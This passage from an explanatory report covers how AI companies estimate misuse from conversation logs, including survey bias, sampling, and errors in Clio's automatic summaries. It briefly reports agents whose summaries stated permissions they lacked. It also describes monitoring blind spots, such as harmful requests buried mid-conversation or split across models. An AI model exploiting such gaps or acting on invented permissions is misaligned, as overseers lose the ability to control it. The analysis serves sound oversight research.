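| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Households with a known phone number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | A panel recruited by postal address | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its organisers recruited panel members by post and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. Its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April 2021. The CDC figures may also have had errors, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the calculations assuming those figures were off by 5% or 10%.

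Weighting did not solve the problem. The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine, and its weights did not correct for education. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Weights can give each group its correct share of the sample, but they cannot correct for differences between the people who answer and others in the same group. A company that weighted its logs by country or subscription plan would face the same limit.

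The surveys also got the trend wrong, because their errors grew from a few points in January to 17 and 14 points in May. A constant bias would have cancelled out in a comparison between months, which is why analysts often trust a trend more than a level.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a survey with 2,700.

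Part of the error in these surveys came from people refusing to answer, a problem log analysis largely avoids. But the CDC's records revealed the surveys' error, and companies have no official count of AI-assisted fraud to check their estimates against. A company cannot find $\rho$ from its sample alone, because the sample contains only people who were included. Meng's identity also assumes that the recorded values are correct, so it leaves out error from mislabelling.

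### What no company's log contains

Coverage error depends on what a conclusion is meant to describe. A figure can be accurate for requests to Claude for help with fraud but be a poor measure of all fraud committed with AI, because much of that fraud involves other AI systems.

Some misuse may happen on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, and the conversations stay on that person's machine. People whom a company has banned, or whose requests its assistant refuses, have a reason to switch to these models. If they do, misuse will fall in the company's logs even though the total has not changed.

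A company's logs also leave out conversations that people have with other companies' assistants. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio could miss harm that someone spreads over requests to different models. If a fraudster asked one company's assistant for a polite letter about a late payment, another's to translate it and a third's to write code that sends emails in bulk, each company would see an ordinary request.

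Logs also don't record what happens after a conversation ends. They can show that someone asked for a letter that appears to come from a bank, but not whether they sent it or whether anyone lost money. Some harmful requests fail because the assistant refuses, while a person may do serious damage with text that looks harmless. Even a complete count of conversations is therefore a poor measure of harm.

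Some users presumably avoid or disguise certain subjects because they think the company is watching. The evidence for this is thin. *ShareChat (2025)*, a dataset of conversations that people had published through share links, mentions "observer bias" in datasets whose users know their conversations are being collected, but does not measure it. Shared conversations are also a selective sample, because people choose which ones to show.

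WildChat suggests that many people are not deterred by knowing that others may read their chats. Its users agreed to make their chats public, yet about 1.5 million of the roughly 4.7 million conversations in the full dataset were flagged as toxic. These users were anonymous, however, and customers with a named account and a credit card on file may be more careful. It is also impossible to tell from the data how many people read the terms and left.

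### How much do users of different services differ?

One company's logs leave out conversations with other assistants, which matters if people use those assistants differently. Tamkin and colleagues tested this by running Clio on WildChat and on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million conversations from a website where visitors compare language models. Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in every dataset, but the other main uses differed markedly.

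On Claude.ai, writing, research and education each made up 6% to 10% of conversations. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what the models would do, including a large cluster that Clio named "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". Many visitors to a site for comparing models may want to test the models' limits, so the share of abusive requests there is a poor estimate of the share on Claude.

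*AI Fiction in the Wild (2026)* points out that recent company usage reports do not mention erotic or pornographic content. Some users do ask for it, since Clio's safety runs found a network of accounts producing it. The omission could come from excluding conversations from the data, the choice of categories or a decision about what to publish.

Outside researchers rely heavily on WildChat because they cannot see the companies' logs, but its users are unusual. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, which probably attracted technically minded people. Nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT (2026)*. In the ChatGPT histories that users donated for the same paper, conversations averaged 6 turns, compared with 2.6 in WildChat.

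Some of WildChat's users were probably programs. *A paradox of AI fluency (2026)* estimates that over 200,000 transcripts came from one person running an automated agent. *Adopt ≠ Adapt (2026)* used only conversations from before September 2024 because it found many templated requests, for tasks such as translation, late in the collection period.

Researchers then remove more conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions (2026)* dropped those tagged as adversarial or explicit before drawing its sample of 100,000. This makes sense for studying how assistants fail ordinary users, but anyone who reused the sample to estimate misuse would get too low a figure, because most of the misuse had been removed.

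Conversation datasets can cover very different populations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's categories to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia. It classified 61.1% as work-related, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global Signals data, and found that users wanted something done in 74.8%, compared with 39.8%. Location explains some of the gap, since the work-related share within WildChat ranged from 40.9% in the United Kingdom to 83.8% in China. Ma and colleagues warn that the two sources also differ in period, users and procedure, so the figures do not show that Australians use AI for work unusually often.

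Self-expression, which includes chitchat and role play, rose from below 10% of the Australian conversations for most of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues interpret this as people using ChatGPT in a wider range of ways. But the entire rise occurred during the period that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* discarded because of automated traffic, so a change in the service's users or automated traffic is at least as plausible an explanation.

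OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures for coding also differ. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about computer programming, while a 2025 Anthropic study by Handa and colleagues put the share for Claude at 33%. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap to Claude having different users and to the Claude study counting only conversations that might involve a task from someone's job.

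ChatGPT's work-related messages allow a fairer comparison with Claude. Technical Help, which includes programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from 18% of these messages in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. Restricting both figures to work narrows the gap, but Claude's share is still around two to three times as high. Differences between the two groups of users probably explain much of the remaining gap, although one study counted messages and the other counted conversations.

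Chatterji and colleagues argue that their data better approximates the average chatbot user because ChatGPT has a much larger user base. By one estimate they cite, ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025, and in Meng's identity a larger share of the population reduces the error. Their argument is reasonable for common uses but weaker for uses that concentrate on other products.

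Programming may be partly missing from the data. Over a year, Technical Help fell from 12% to about 5% of all ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to agents such as Codex, which their data do not cover. If so, part of the apparent loss of interest in coding with AI would come from programmers who did so much of it that they switched to better tools.

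## How do the sample and the unit of counting change the result?

Companies usually analyse only a sample of the conversations they cover, and they have to decide whether to count messages, conversations or people. The choice of sample or unit can make a published share several times larger or smaller.

### Two ways to sample the same log

For some Clio runs, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations at random, so a conversation of two turns was as likely to be selected as one of fifty. They gave Clio each transcript up to its latest turn. For other runs, they sampled Claude's replies at random. When several sampled replies came from one conversation, they kept only the latest and gave Clio the transcript up to that point. Long conversations contain more replies, so they were more likely to enter these samples.

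A log of ten conversations might contain eight quick questions with two replies each and two coding sessions with twelve replies each. Coding then makes up 2 of the 10 conversations (20%) but 24 of the 40 replies (60%). Both figures are correct, because the 20% measures how often people come to the assistant for code and the 60% measures how much of its output is for coding.

Removing duplicates pulls the reply-based figure back towards 20%, and how far depends on the size of the sample. If an analyst draws a fraction $f$ of all replies, a conversation with $L$ replies enters the sample with probability

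$$1-(1-f)^L.$$

In a large log with the same mix, coding would make up 59% of the conversations in a 1% sample, 49% in a 10% sample and 25% in a 50% sample. Two analysts could apply the same method to the same log and get different results only because one could afford a larger sample.

Sampling replies also cuts transcripts short, because each transcript ends at the sampled reply. Suppose a user asks for a scam email in the eleventh of twelve exchanges. If the analyst draws one reply from the conversation at random, there is a 10 in 12 chance that Clio receives a transcript that ends before the request.

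| Clio analysis (2024) | Conversations | Dates | What Anthropic sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| General usage | 1,000,000 | 17–24 October | Conversations |
| Safety classifiers | 500,000 | 31 October–13 November | Conversations |
| Languages | 2,281,911 | 24 October–13 November | Replies |
| Privacy tests | 25,000 | 8–14 November | Replies |

The ranking of Claude's most common uses counts each conversation equally, while the comparison between languages gives long conversations extra weight. In that comparison, Japanese and Chinese conversations were more likely than others to discuss elder care. Unusually long Japanese conversations about elder care would raise the measured rate for Japanese even if such conversations were no more common than in other languages.

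OpenAI made a similar change to its sampling method. Chatterji and colleagues drew conversations first and then one message from each, so a message in a long conversation was less likely to be selected than one in a short conversation. The Signals series samples uniformly from all messages, and OpenAI notes that some shares differ as a result. In the ten-conversation log, coding's share would be about 20% under the older method and about 60% under the newer one. Anyone who combined the two series could mistake the change in method for a change in behaviour.

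The older method also affects the estimate that 27% of messages, or 716 million a day, were for work. Chatterji and colleagues describe weights that correct for a sampling rate that varied over time, but apparently not for conversation length. If work conversations made up 27% of all conversations and were one and a half times as long as the others, they would contain about 36% of messages, or more than 900 million a day.

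### Messages, conversations and people

Counting people can give yet another answer. In the invented example, fraud makes up 0.1% of conversations but only 0.05% of accounts. The gap arises because the average fraud account holds 20 fraud conversations, while the average account holds 10 conversations of any kind:

$$\frac{\text{share of conversations}}{\text{share of accounts}}=\frac{\text{fraud conversations per fraud account}}{\text{conversations per account}}=\frac{20}{10}=2.$$

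The two shares can also change independently, and a company could truthfully report either one. If the company banned 250 of the 500 fraud accounts and the other 250 doubled their activity, fraud's share of accounts would halve while its share of conversations stayed the same.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates both the share of users and the share of messages that involve mental health, and the share of users is larger.

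| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Even a rate of one message in 10,000 can involve many people. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that about 560,000 people a week could be showing signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million could be showing signs of suicidal thinking.

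The message share is smaller because these people also use ChatGPT for other things. In July 2025 users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 for each of the 700 million weekly users. If that average still held in October, people in the psychosis and mania group sent about four messages a week that showed such signs. Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the number could be anywhere from about two to six. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI defined the user and message counts differently. It counted users only if their conversations included explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, but a message could also count if it had implicit indicators or expressed suicidal thoughts.

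The share of users affected also depends on the length of the period measured. If the 0.15% affected each week were entirely different people every time, nearly 8% of a fixed group of users would be affected over a year, but if they were the same people, the yearly share would still be 0.15%. The weekly figure is consistent with both cases, which would call for very different responses.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a follow-up from May, contains no new prevalence figures but explains that some risks emerge only across separate conversations, so a later conversation can look harmless on its own. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs for rare, high-risk situations. Signals separates each message from its account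 before classifying it, and its model receives only that message and earlier ones from the same conversation. Signals would therefore miss a pattern across conversations even if it labelled every message correctly.

To follow people over time, a company has to sample users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracked 0.1% of users who had joined between October 2025 and May 2026, and found that after six months they sent 50% more messages per day than when they signed up. With a sample of messages, a company can't distinguish this kind of growth from the arrival of new, more active users.

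Chatterji and colleagues sampled a group of about 130,000 users in two ways. One sample contained 1.58 million messages and represented people in proportion to how many messages they sent. The other took at most six messages from each person, which stops a few heavy users from dominating the results. Six messages are enough to describe common uses but rarely reveal an uncommon one. If 1% of someone's messages concern fraud, six chosen at random will include at least one about fraud only about 6% of the time.

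### How precise is the Signals sample?

For version 1.0 of Signals, OpenAI drew its 100,000 messages a month from a log that was itself a sample. Changes in the logging system caused some days to supply too many messages and others too few. To correct this, OpenAI weighted each message by its day's true share of the month's messages divided by that day's share of the sample. If a day produced 3% of the month's messages but 2% of the sampled ones, each of its sampled messages would count as 1.5 messages.

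Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, but the loss is small because no weight in version 1.0 exceeded 1.5. The effective sample size is roughly the number of messages divided by the average squared weight. With an average weight of 1 and a maximum of 1.5, it cannot fall below about 67,000.

For a topic that accounts for 10% of messages, a simple random sample of 100,000 messages has a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. If a single US state supplied only 200 of those messages, the margin for that state would be about 4 points, so the topic's share there could appear to rise from 8% to 12% in a month when nothing had changed. Quadrupling the number of messages only halves the margin.

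Pooling several months reduces the margin of error. Version 1.0 gave state figures only as averages for 2025. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) extends the series and bases its US regional figures on the period from the first quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. If the imagined state supplied 200 messages in each of those 21 months, the margin would shrink to about 0.9 points. However, a pooled figure doesn't show changes within the period. The size of the monthly sample may also have changed since version 1.0.

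Breakdowns by topic have the same problem. Games and role play made up 0.4% of messages in the 2025 study, or about 400 in a sample of 100,000. Dividing those messages among the six age groups in Signals would leave fewer than 70 per group on average. OpenAI publishes seven broad topics instead and groups rare work activities together, partly to make the figures more robust. The random noise OpenAI adds for privacy also distorts small groups the most.

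### How often does a sample catch rare misuse?

In the invented example, 8,000,000 of the company's conversations remain after the exclusions, and 6,000 of them are about fraud. A random sample of 100,000 would contain 75 fraud conversations on average. The standard deviation of such a count is close to its square root, about 8.7, so 95% of samples would contain between about 58 and 92.

A single month therefore gives a rough estimate of the rate, between 0.058% and 0.092%. Even the upper end is below the true 0.1% because of the excluded conversations. Comparing months is harder because both counts vary. The counts would have to differ by about 24 cases, or roughly a third, before chance became an unlikely explanation, so an increase of a quarter would usually go unnoticed.

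Individual schemes are even easier to miss. Suppose that one scheme consists of 50 conversations. The sample contains one conversation in 80, so the chance that it includes none of the 50 is

$$\left(\frac{79}{80}\right)^{50}\approx 0.53.$$

In another 34% of samples, exactly one of the 50 appears, and it looks like an isolated request. Only 13% of samples would give analysts two or more to compare. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

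A behaviour can be missing from a sample but still occur in the full set of conversations. If its prevalence is $p$, a sample of $n$ conversations contains no cases with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. An analyst who finds no cases in a sample of 100,000 can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.003%, with 95% confidence. The 8,000,000 conversations could still contain up to about 240 cases.

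**Sampling accounts.** The analyst could instead choose 10,000 of the 1,000,000 accounts and read all their conversations. Leaving the exclusions aside, this would again yield about 100,000 conversations and, on average, 100 fraud cases, but the cases would come from only about five accounts. If every fraud account held exactly 20 cases, the count would have a standard deviation of about 45, compared with 10 for a random sample of conversations. The 100,000 conversations would estimate prevalence only as precisely as 5,000 drawn independently. However, after finding a fraud account, the analyst could read all 20 of its fraud conversations together.

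Sampling error disappears if the company processes every covered conversation. At Clio's estimated 2024 cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, processing all 8,000,000 would cost about $3,900. A service with a billion conversations a month would pay about $490,000 each month, so sampling still saves the largest companies a significant amount.

Researchers without access to a company's logs sometimes estimate rates from public data, which is far less precise. OpenAI compared how often its models misbehaved on public WildChat conversations with how often they did in real traffic. For 95% of the comparisons, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about eleven of the real one. That is close enough to be useful when rates range from one in ten to one in 100,000, but not to determine whether misuse has doubled.

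### Screening for a theme first

Another way to find rare behaviour is to have a cheap model select conversations on a theme before the main analysis. Clio uses Claude 3 Haiku, which receives a conversation and one question and must answer only "Yes" or "No". For the 2024 election monitoring, the question was whether the conversation related to US politics or voting "at all (even if only loosely)". This broad wording reduces the risk of missing relevant conversations but lets in more irrelevant ones, which later steps can sort out.

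Anthropic also screened for conversations in which Claude operated a computer. These were probably easier to identify than election-related conversations, because computer use leaves distinctive actions in the log, whereas someone writing campaign material may never mention an election.

Screening can have a large benefit. Suppose the company in the invented example screens all 8,000,000 covered conversations for fraud, and the screener catches 90% of the 6,000 fraud cases but also selects 0.5% of the harmless conversations. It passes on 5,400 fraud cases and about 40,000 harmless conversations. Fraud now makes up about 12% of the material, up from 0.075%, and the main analysis processes about 45,000 conversations instead of the 100,000 in the random sample.

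The other 600 cases never reach the later steps. If the screener missed cases at random, the analyst could divide the 5,400 by 0.9 to recover the total. But its mistakes are likely to follow a pattern. If a gang uses the same disguised request in all 50 of its conversations, a screener that misses one will probably miss most of the others. A random sample has a 47% chance of including at least one of the 50, however well the gang disguises them. A later step would still have to recognise it.

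Screening also changes what a percentage means. The 12% is a share of the selected conversations, so a stricter screener would raise it even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. To calculate prevalence, the analyst needs to know how many conversations were screened and how many were selected. Tamkin and colleagues give sample sizes for four analyses but not for the election monitoring, so readers cannot convert its findings into rates.

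The analyst can estimate the losses by checking a random sample of the rejected conversations with a better model or human readers. The original difficulty remains, because the missed cases are even rarer than fraud was before the screening. In the example, a sample of 100,000 rejected conversations would contain only seven or eight of the 600 missed cases. Even if the checkers recognised every one, their estimate of the total missed could plausibly range from about 200 to about 1,000.

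## What do automatic summaries leave out or distort?

In the invented example, a random sample of 100,000 conversations contains, on average, 75 about fraud. Clio groups conversations by their summaries, so it can place a fraud conversation correctly only if the summary mentions the fraud.

Besides setting rules on length, language, names and good or bad faith, Tamkin and colleagues told Claude 3 Haiku not to hesitate to describe harmful topics, because monitoring needs specific descriptions. They asked it for the user's overall request and started its answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", which steers the model towards naming a single request.

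### What each instruction can remove

All the conversations and summaries in this table are invented.

| Instruction | Conversation | Possible summary | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the overall request | A user asks for six drafts of a letter about a blocked bank account. The last message reveals that pensioners will get it and should reply with their PINs. | The user asked for help drafting a letter about a blocked account. | A purpose revealed late |
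| Use at most two sentences | Forty questions about spreadsheets end with a request for a text message demanding a fake parcel fee. | The user asked for help with spreadsheet formulas. | The second request |
| Leave out proper nouns | A user wants an email to a named hospital's payroll office that appears to come from its finance director. | The user asked for a workplace email about payroll. | The target |
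| Write in English | A Colombian user wants to invite colleagues to "hacer una vaca", literally "make a cow", which means to pool money. | The user asked for a message about a cow. | The idiom |
| Assume neither good nor bad faith | A user wants a copy of a bank's login page and adds "obviously I own the bank, haha". | The user asked for a login page for their bank. | The sarcasm |

A capable model would avoid several of these mistakes, but even a perfect model would have to omit the hospital's name. If ten accounts targeted that hospital, their summaries would look like ten unrelated requests for office emails. Authorised staff could open the conversations in a safety run, but only if something else had made them suspicious.

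Real summaries also omit details that the model wasn't told to leave out. One WildChat user asked why a gaming crew would want to play ranked matches when the top crews were online rather than offline. The summary in Tamkin and colleagues' paper mentioned the matches and the top crews but omitted the comparison, which was the point of the question. It also named the game, which broke the rule on proper nouns. Another user pasted in a history question marked "(1 Point)", which suggests a graded quiz. The summary described a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies and England but omitted the point marking, the only hint of possible cheating.

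Privacy is a better reason than cost for the two-sentence limit, since a longer summary has more room for details that identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that writing the summaries accounts for about a quarter of the cost of a Clio run, so doubling their length would raise the total by less than a third.

### How often are Clio's summaries accurate?

Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries against the original conversations. Half of the conversations were drawn at random from Free and Pro accounts, and the other half from those whose last turn Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. Raters judged whether each summary "accurately reflects the exchange", and accepted 93% in the random half and 98% in the flagged half.

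These figures are imprecise because each half contains only 100 conversations. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 86% to 97% for the random conversations and 93% to 99% for the flagged ones. Among a million ordinary conversations, between about 34,000 and 138,000 could have inaccurate summaries. The five-point gap between the two halves could easily be due to chance.

The 98% is also a poor guide to hidden misuse. It describes conversations in which a classifier had already detected possible harm in the most recent turn. Fraud that evaded the classifiers would not appear in the flagged half, and would rarely appear in a random 100 conversations.

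Stricter raters would have found more errors. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators look for ten kinds of error in summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. The conversations had 4 to 20 turns, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote the summaries. The annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries. The researchers define hallucination broadly, including events in the wrong order and words with a changed meaning as well as invented content.

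Anthropic's raters would probably have accepted many of those summaries, because a summary with two turns swapped still reflects the exchange. Their standard is reasonable for finding out what people talk about, but too loose for distinguishing someone who wants to write a scam from someone who wants to recognise one, since that distinction can depend on a single word.

### Omission

Tamkin and colleagues found that summaries failed mainly by leaving things out. When a long conversation covered several topics, the summary sometimes omitted some of the user's requests.

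Larger tests of other models have had similar results. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 English conversations, from everyday chats to meetings. They measured completeness as the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary includes, and faithfulness as the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports.

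| Model | Completeness, all conversations | Completeness, meetings | Faithfulness, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 80.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 36.5% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.7% | 27.6% | 96.1% |

The three models are almost equally faithful, but the small one leaves out nearly three-quarters of the key facts in a meeting. Claude 3 Haiku was also a small, cheap model, although Zhou and colleagues did not test any version of Claude. They also set no limit on summary length, and a two-sentence limit would presumably have lowered completeness further. A company that switches to a newer model for its summaries should therefore expect fewer omissions, but has to repeat the validation to find out how many remain.

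A summary can also avoid mistakes by being vague. *SAUCE* (2026), a study of conversation summaries, found that GPT-4o's were the most accurate but covered less detail than other models'. One summary in the paper describes the speakers in a Spanish conversation as discussing "various personal and familial updates", which is hard to fault but gives the reader almost no useful information.

Summaries are most likely to leave out the middle of a conversation. In Ramnath and colleagues' data, 29.7% of summaries failed to mention at least one turn, usually one in the middle. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) also found that when five models summarised European Parliament debates, they tended to omit speeches from the middle, whatever their content. A summary might therefore miss a harmful request placed between two long stretches of harmless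 chat, even if the user doesn't know about this weakness.

When Clio's summaries omitted something, they typically kept the more harmful request if there was one. This helps a safety team, because a request for a scam message is more likely to appear in the summary even if the same conversation includes forty questions about spreadsheets. But it also makes cluster sizes misleading as a measure of how common harmful requests are. Suppose 1,000 conversations each contain nine ordinary requests and one harmful one, and every summary keeps only the harmful one. All 1,000 conversations would be correctly counted as containing harm, but an analyst who read that count as a share of activity would conclude that every request was harmful, when only 10% were.

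Harmful conversations are too rare for this to change the picture of ordinary use much. Omission matters more there, and it mostly affects small tasks that people do along the way. If 10% of conversations were only about translation and another 10% included it as a side task, summaries that kept only the main request would show translation in 10% of conversations instead of 20%.

In the invented example, suppose the summaries keep the fraud request in 90% of cases. This is lower than Anthropic's 98% because some of the fraud is too well disguised for a classifier to flag. On average, 67.5 of the 75 fraud conversations in the sample would still be recognisable from their summaries.

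In a single month, this loss of 7.5 cases is smaller than the sampling error of about 17 cases in either direction. Over a year, twelve such samples would contain about 900 fraud conversations, and the summaries would lose 90 of them, which is more than the sampling error of about 59.

### Invention

A model can also add something that was never in the conversation. Tamkin and colleagues list this error among Clio's limitations, along with misread slang and missed sarcasm, but they did not measure it separately when they checked 200 summaries.

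The best measurements come from AI agents, which carry out long tasks and periodically replace their history with a summary so they can continue. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave agents invented office and coding tasks with an exact record of what they were allowed to do. In 1.2% of the summaries from one small open-weight model and 2.4% from another, the agent stated a restriction that did not exist. In 0.1% and 1.3%, it stated a permission it did not have. For example, one summary reported that a manager had approved a change, although the manager had since withdrawn the approval. The true rates may be higher, because Chu's AI readers examined only the summaries a rule-based filter had picked out.

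Rates of this size would matter a great deal for a rare behaviour. If Clio's summariser invented a fraudulent purpose for one harmless conversation in 10,000, the sample in the hypothetical example would gain about ten false cases, more than the 7.5 it had lost. A check of 200 conversations could not detect such a low rate. The rest of the example assumes that the summaries invent no fraud.

The wording of a prompt can lead a model to invent details. The prompt for Chu's agents originally included the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced this with a sentence explaining where such requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Clio's prompt tells the model that specific descriptions of harmful conversations are necessary for monitoring, which might similarly lead it to report harm that is not there. Anthropic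 could test this by summarising the same conversations with and without that sentence.

### Changed emphasis

Some summaries mention the right things but change their meaning. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. Its summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code when it followed that instruction.

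Chen and colleagues attribute about 90% of the failures that such summaries caused to omissions, and the rest to invented or altered content, sometimes combined with an omission. They could trace these errors because the agent then did something visibly wrong. When Clio summarises a conversation for analysts, no visible failure follows, so a similar mistake can go unnoticed.

Summaries sometimes report a user's claim as fact. Ramnath and colleagues found this in 20.8% of summaries, often near the beginning, where people tend to explain why they are asking. If a user says that a scam email is for staff training, the summary might describe a trainer preparing a course. This is harmless if the user is honest, but if not, the summary gives the cover story more authority than it had in the conversation.

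Changed meaning is also the hardest of these errors to check automatically. Ramnath and colleagues asked four models to find it and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on summaries with the error and on summaries without it. Guessing would score 50%; GPT-5 scored 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52%. They suggest that the models tolerate more rewording than the human annotators did. Whatever the reason, a company that relied on a model to audit its summaries would learn little about this kind of error.

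### Conversations in other languages

Because Clio's summaries are always in English, the model has to translate many conversations as well as shorten them. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on made-up conversations in 15 languages and measured how often it chose the correct topic from 20 broad options. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English.

This is good evidence that Clio identifies the general subject in any of these languages. But the conversations in this comparison were harmless, and a badly wrong summary can still lead to the right topic. For instance, a summary that reversed who was supposed to send money to whom would still be about money.

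*CS-Sum* (Suresh, Surana and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries of conversations that mix English with Mandarin, Tamil or Malay. Ten models wrote fluent English summaries, but these often contained small errors that greatly changed the meaning. One summary misreported who had confirmed the location of a conference and included made-up opinions for the speakers, yet it scored 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to a human-written summary. Nine of the ten models were small, so the largest current models would probably do better.

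Translating the conversation before summarising it gave most of the models little or no improvement. *Efficient Multilingual Dialogue Processing via Translation Pipelines and Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that translation sometimes obscures who said what and garbles cultural references. In the European Parliament study, Cunningham and colleagues found that summaries were less faithful to speakers of other languages than to English speakers.

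Uneven summary quality can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose fraud requests are equally common in English and Tamil conversations, but summaries keep 95% of them in English and 75% in Tamil. Fraud requests would then appear about a fifth less common in Tamil.

### Summarising long records in stages

Anthropic has a second system, which handles long interactions by summarising in stages. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described it in February 2025, after Anthropic had given Claude the ability to operate a computer. A model first condenses each interaction, which can contain images and hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words), into a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened as a result. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes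 a report on the overall pattern of use, citing representative interactions so that staff can check its conclusions.

Staff compared a varied sample of the individual summaries with the originals and rated 96% as at least mostly accurate and 98% as at least mostly complete. Sumers and colleagues do not give the sample size, so the uncertainty in these figures is unknown. They describe the quality of the overall reports as harder to measure. The system did flag attempts to buy components for explosives, which nobody had told it to look for.

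These results do not apply directly to Clio's research runs. Only Anthropic's safety team uses the staged system, and the team applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original text. The summaries can therefore be longer and more specific than Clio's, and staff can go back to the original text.

Working in stages could still reduce omissions in research runs. Cunningham and colleagues found that telling models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not change which speeches the summaries left out. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results did reduce the neglect of speeches in the middle, but the gap between languages remained. Clio could similarly summarise each request in a long conversation and count the requests.

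*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, also recommends splitting long transcripts. The researchers warn that models sometimes report content that is clearly not in a transcript, and advise requiring the model to cite the passage it relies on. Analysts in a privacy-preserving study may not be allowed to read that passage, but a program could catch some invented content by checking that the quoted words occur in the conversation, then delete the quotation. To catch omissions, the guide recommends also checking a sample of the transcripts in which the model found nothing.

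### When the text does not show the purpose

Even a complete and faithful summary may not reveal what the user intends. Sumers and colleagues give the example of someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The request would look the same whether the user was testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

Survey researchers would call this a validity problem, because the analyst wants to count frauds but can observe only requests. Tamkin and colleagues compared summaries with conversations, but that check cannot detect the problem, because an accurate summary of a request to click a button would pass whether or not the user was a fraudster.

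Suppose 100 people send an assistant the same request for a letter that appears to come from a bank. Twenty are fraudsters, and the others are training staff, writing fiction or satisfying their curiosity. A reader who treats identical requests alike must either count all 100 as fraud, with 80 false alarms, or count none and miss 20 cases. Counting each request as one-fifth of a fraud would give the right total, but an analyst would already need to know that 20% of the senders were fraudsters, which is what the study was meant to find out.

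The instruction to assume neither good nor bad faith stops the summariser from guessing users' intent, which protects innocent users from false suspicion. However, it leaves that judgement to later steps, which often have less information. A neutral two-sentence summary may omit weak clues in the conversation, such as an odd insistence on urgency. Clio's separate harm score is based on the conversation itself and may reflect some of these clues.

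Evidence from outside the conversation can sometimes settle the question. One request to click a button is ambiguous, but thousands of requests from the same account to click on advertisements are much less ambiguous. Sumers and colleagues summarise a user's activity as a whole for this reason. Complaints from victims or a bank's fraud reports could also help if the company can link them to an account.

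Where no such evidence exists, the analyst can count something the text shows, such as requests for messages made to look as if they come from a bank. Different readers could at least agree on which conversations belong in that count. It would not be a count of frauds, because it would include the trainers and novelists and miss fraudsters who ask for something less obvious.

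## How accurate are automatic labels of topic, intent and harm?

A count of requests for messages that imitate a bank's is only useful if a model identifies those requests reliably. Researchers usually test a model's labels by asking people to label some of the same conversations. The published tests are small, and the people in them often disagreed with each other as well as with the model.

### Agreement beyond chance

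The simplest measure of agreement is the share of conversations to which two raters give the same label. It can be misleading, because two raters who call almost everything harmless will usually agree even if they pick their few exceptions at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

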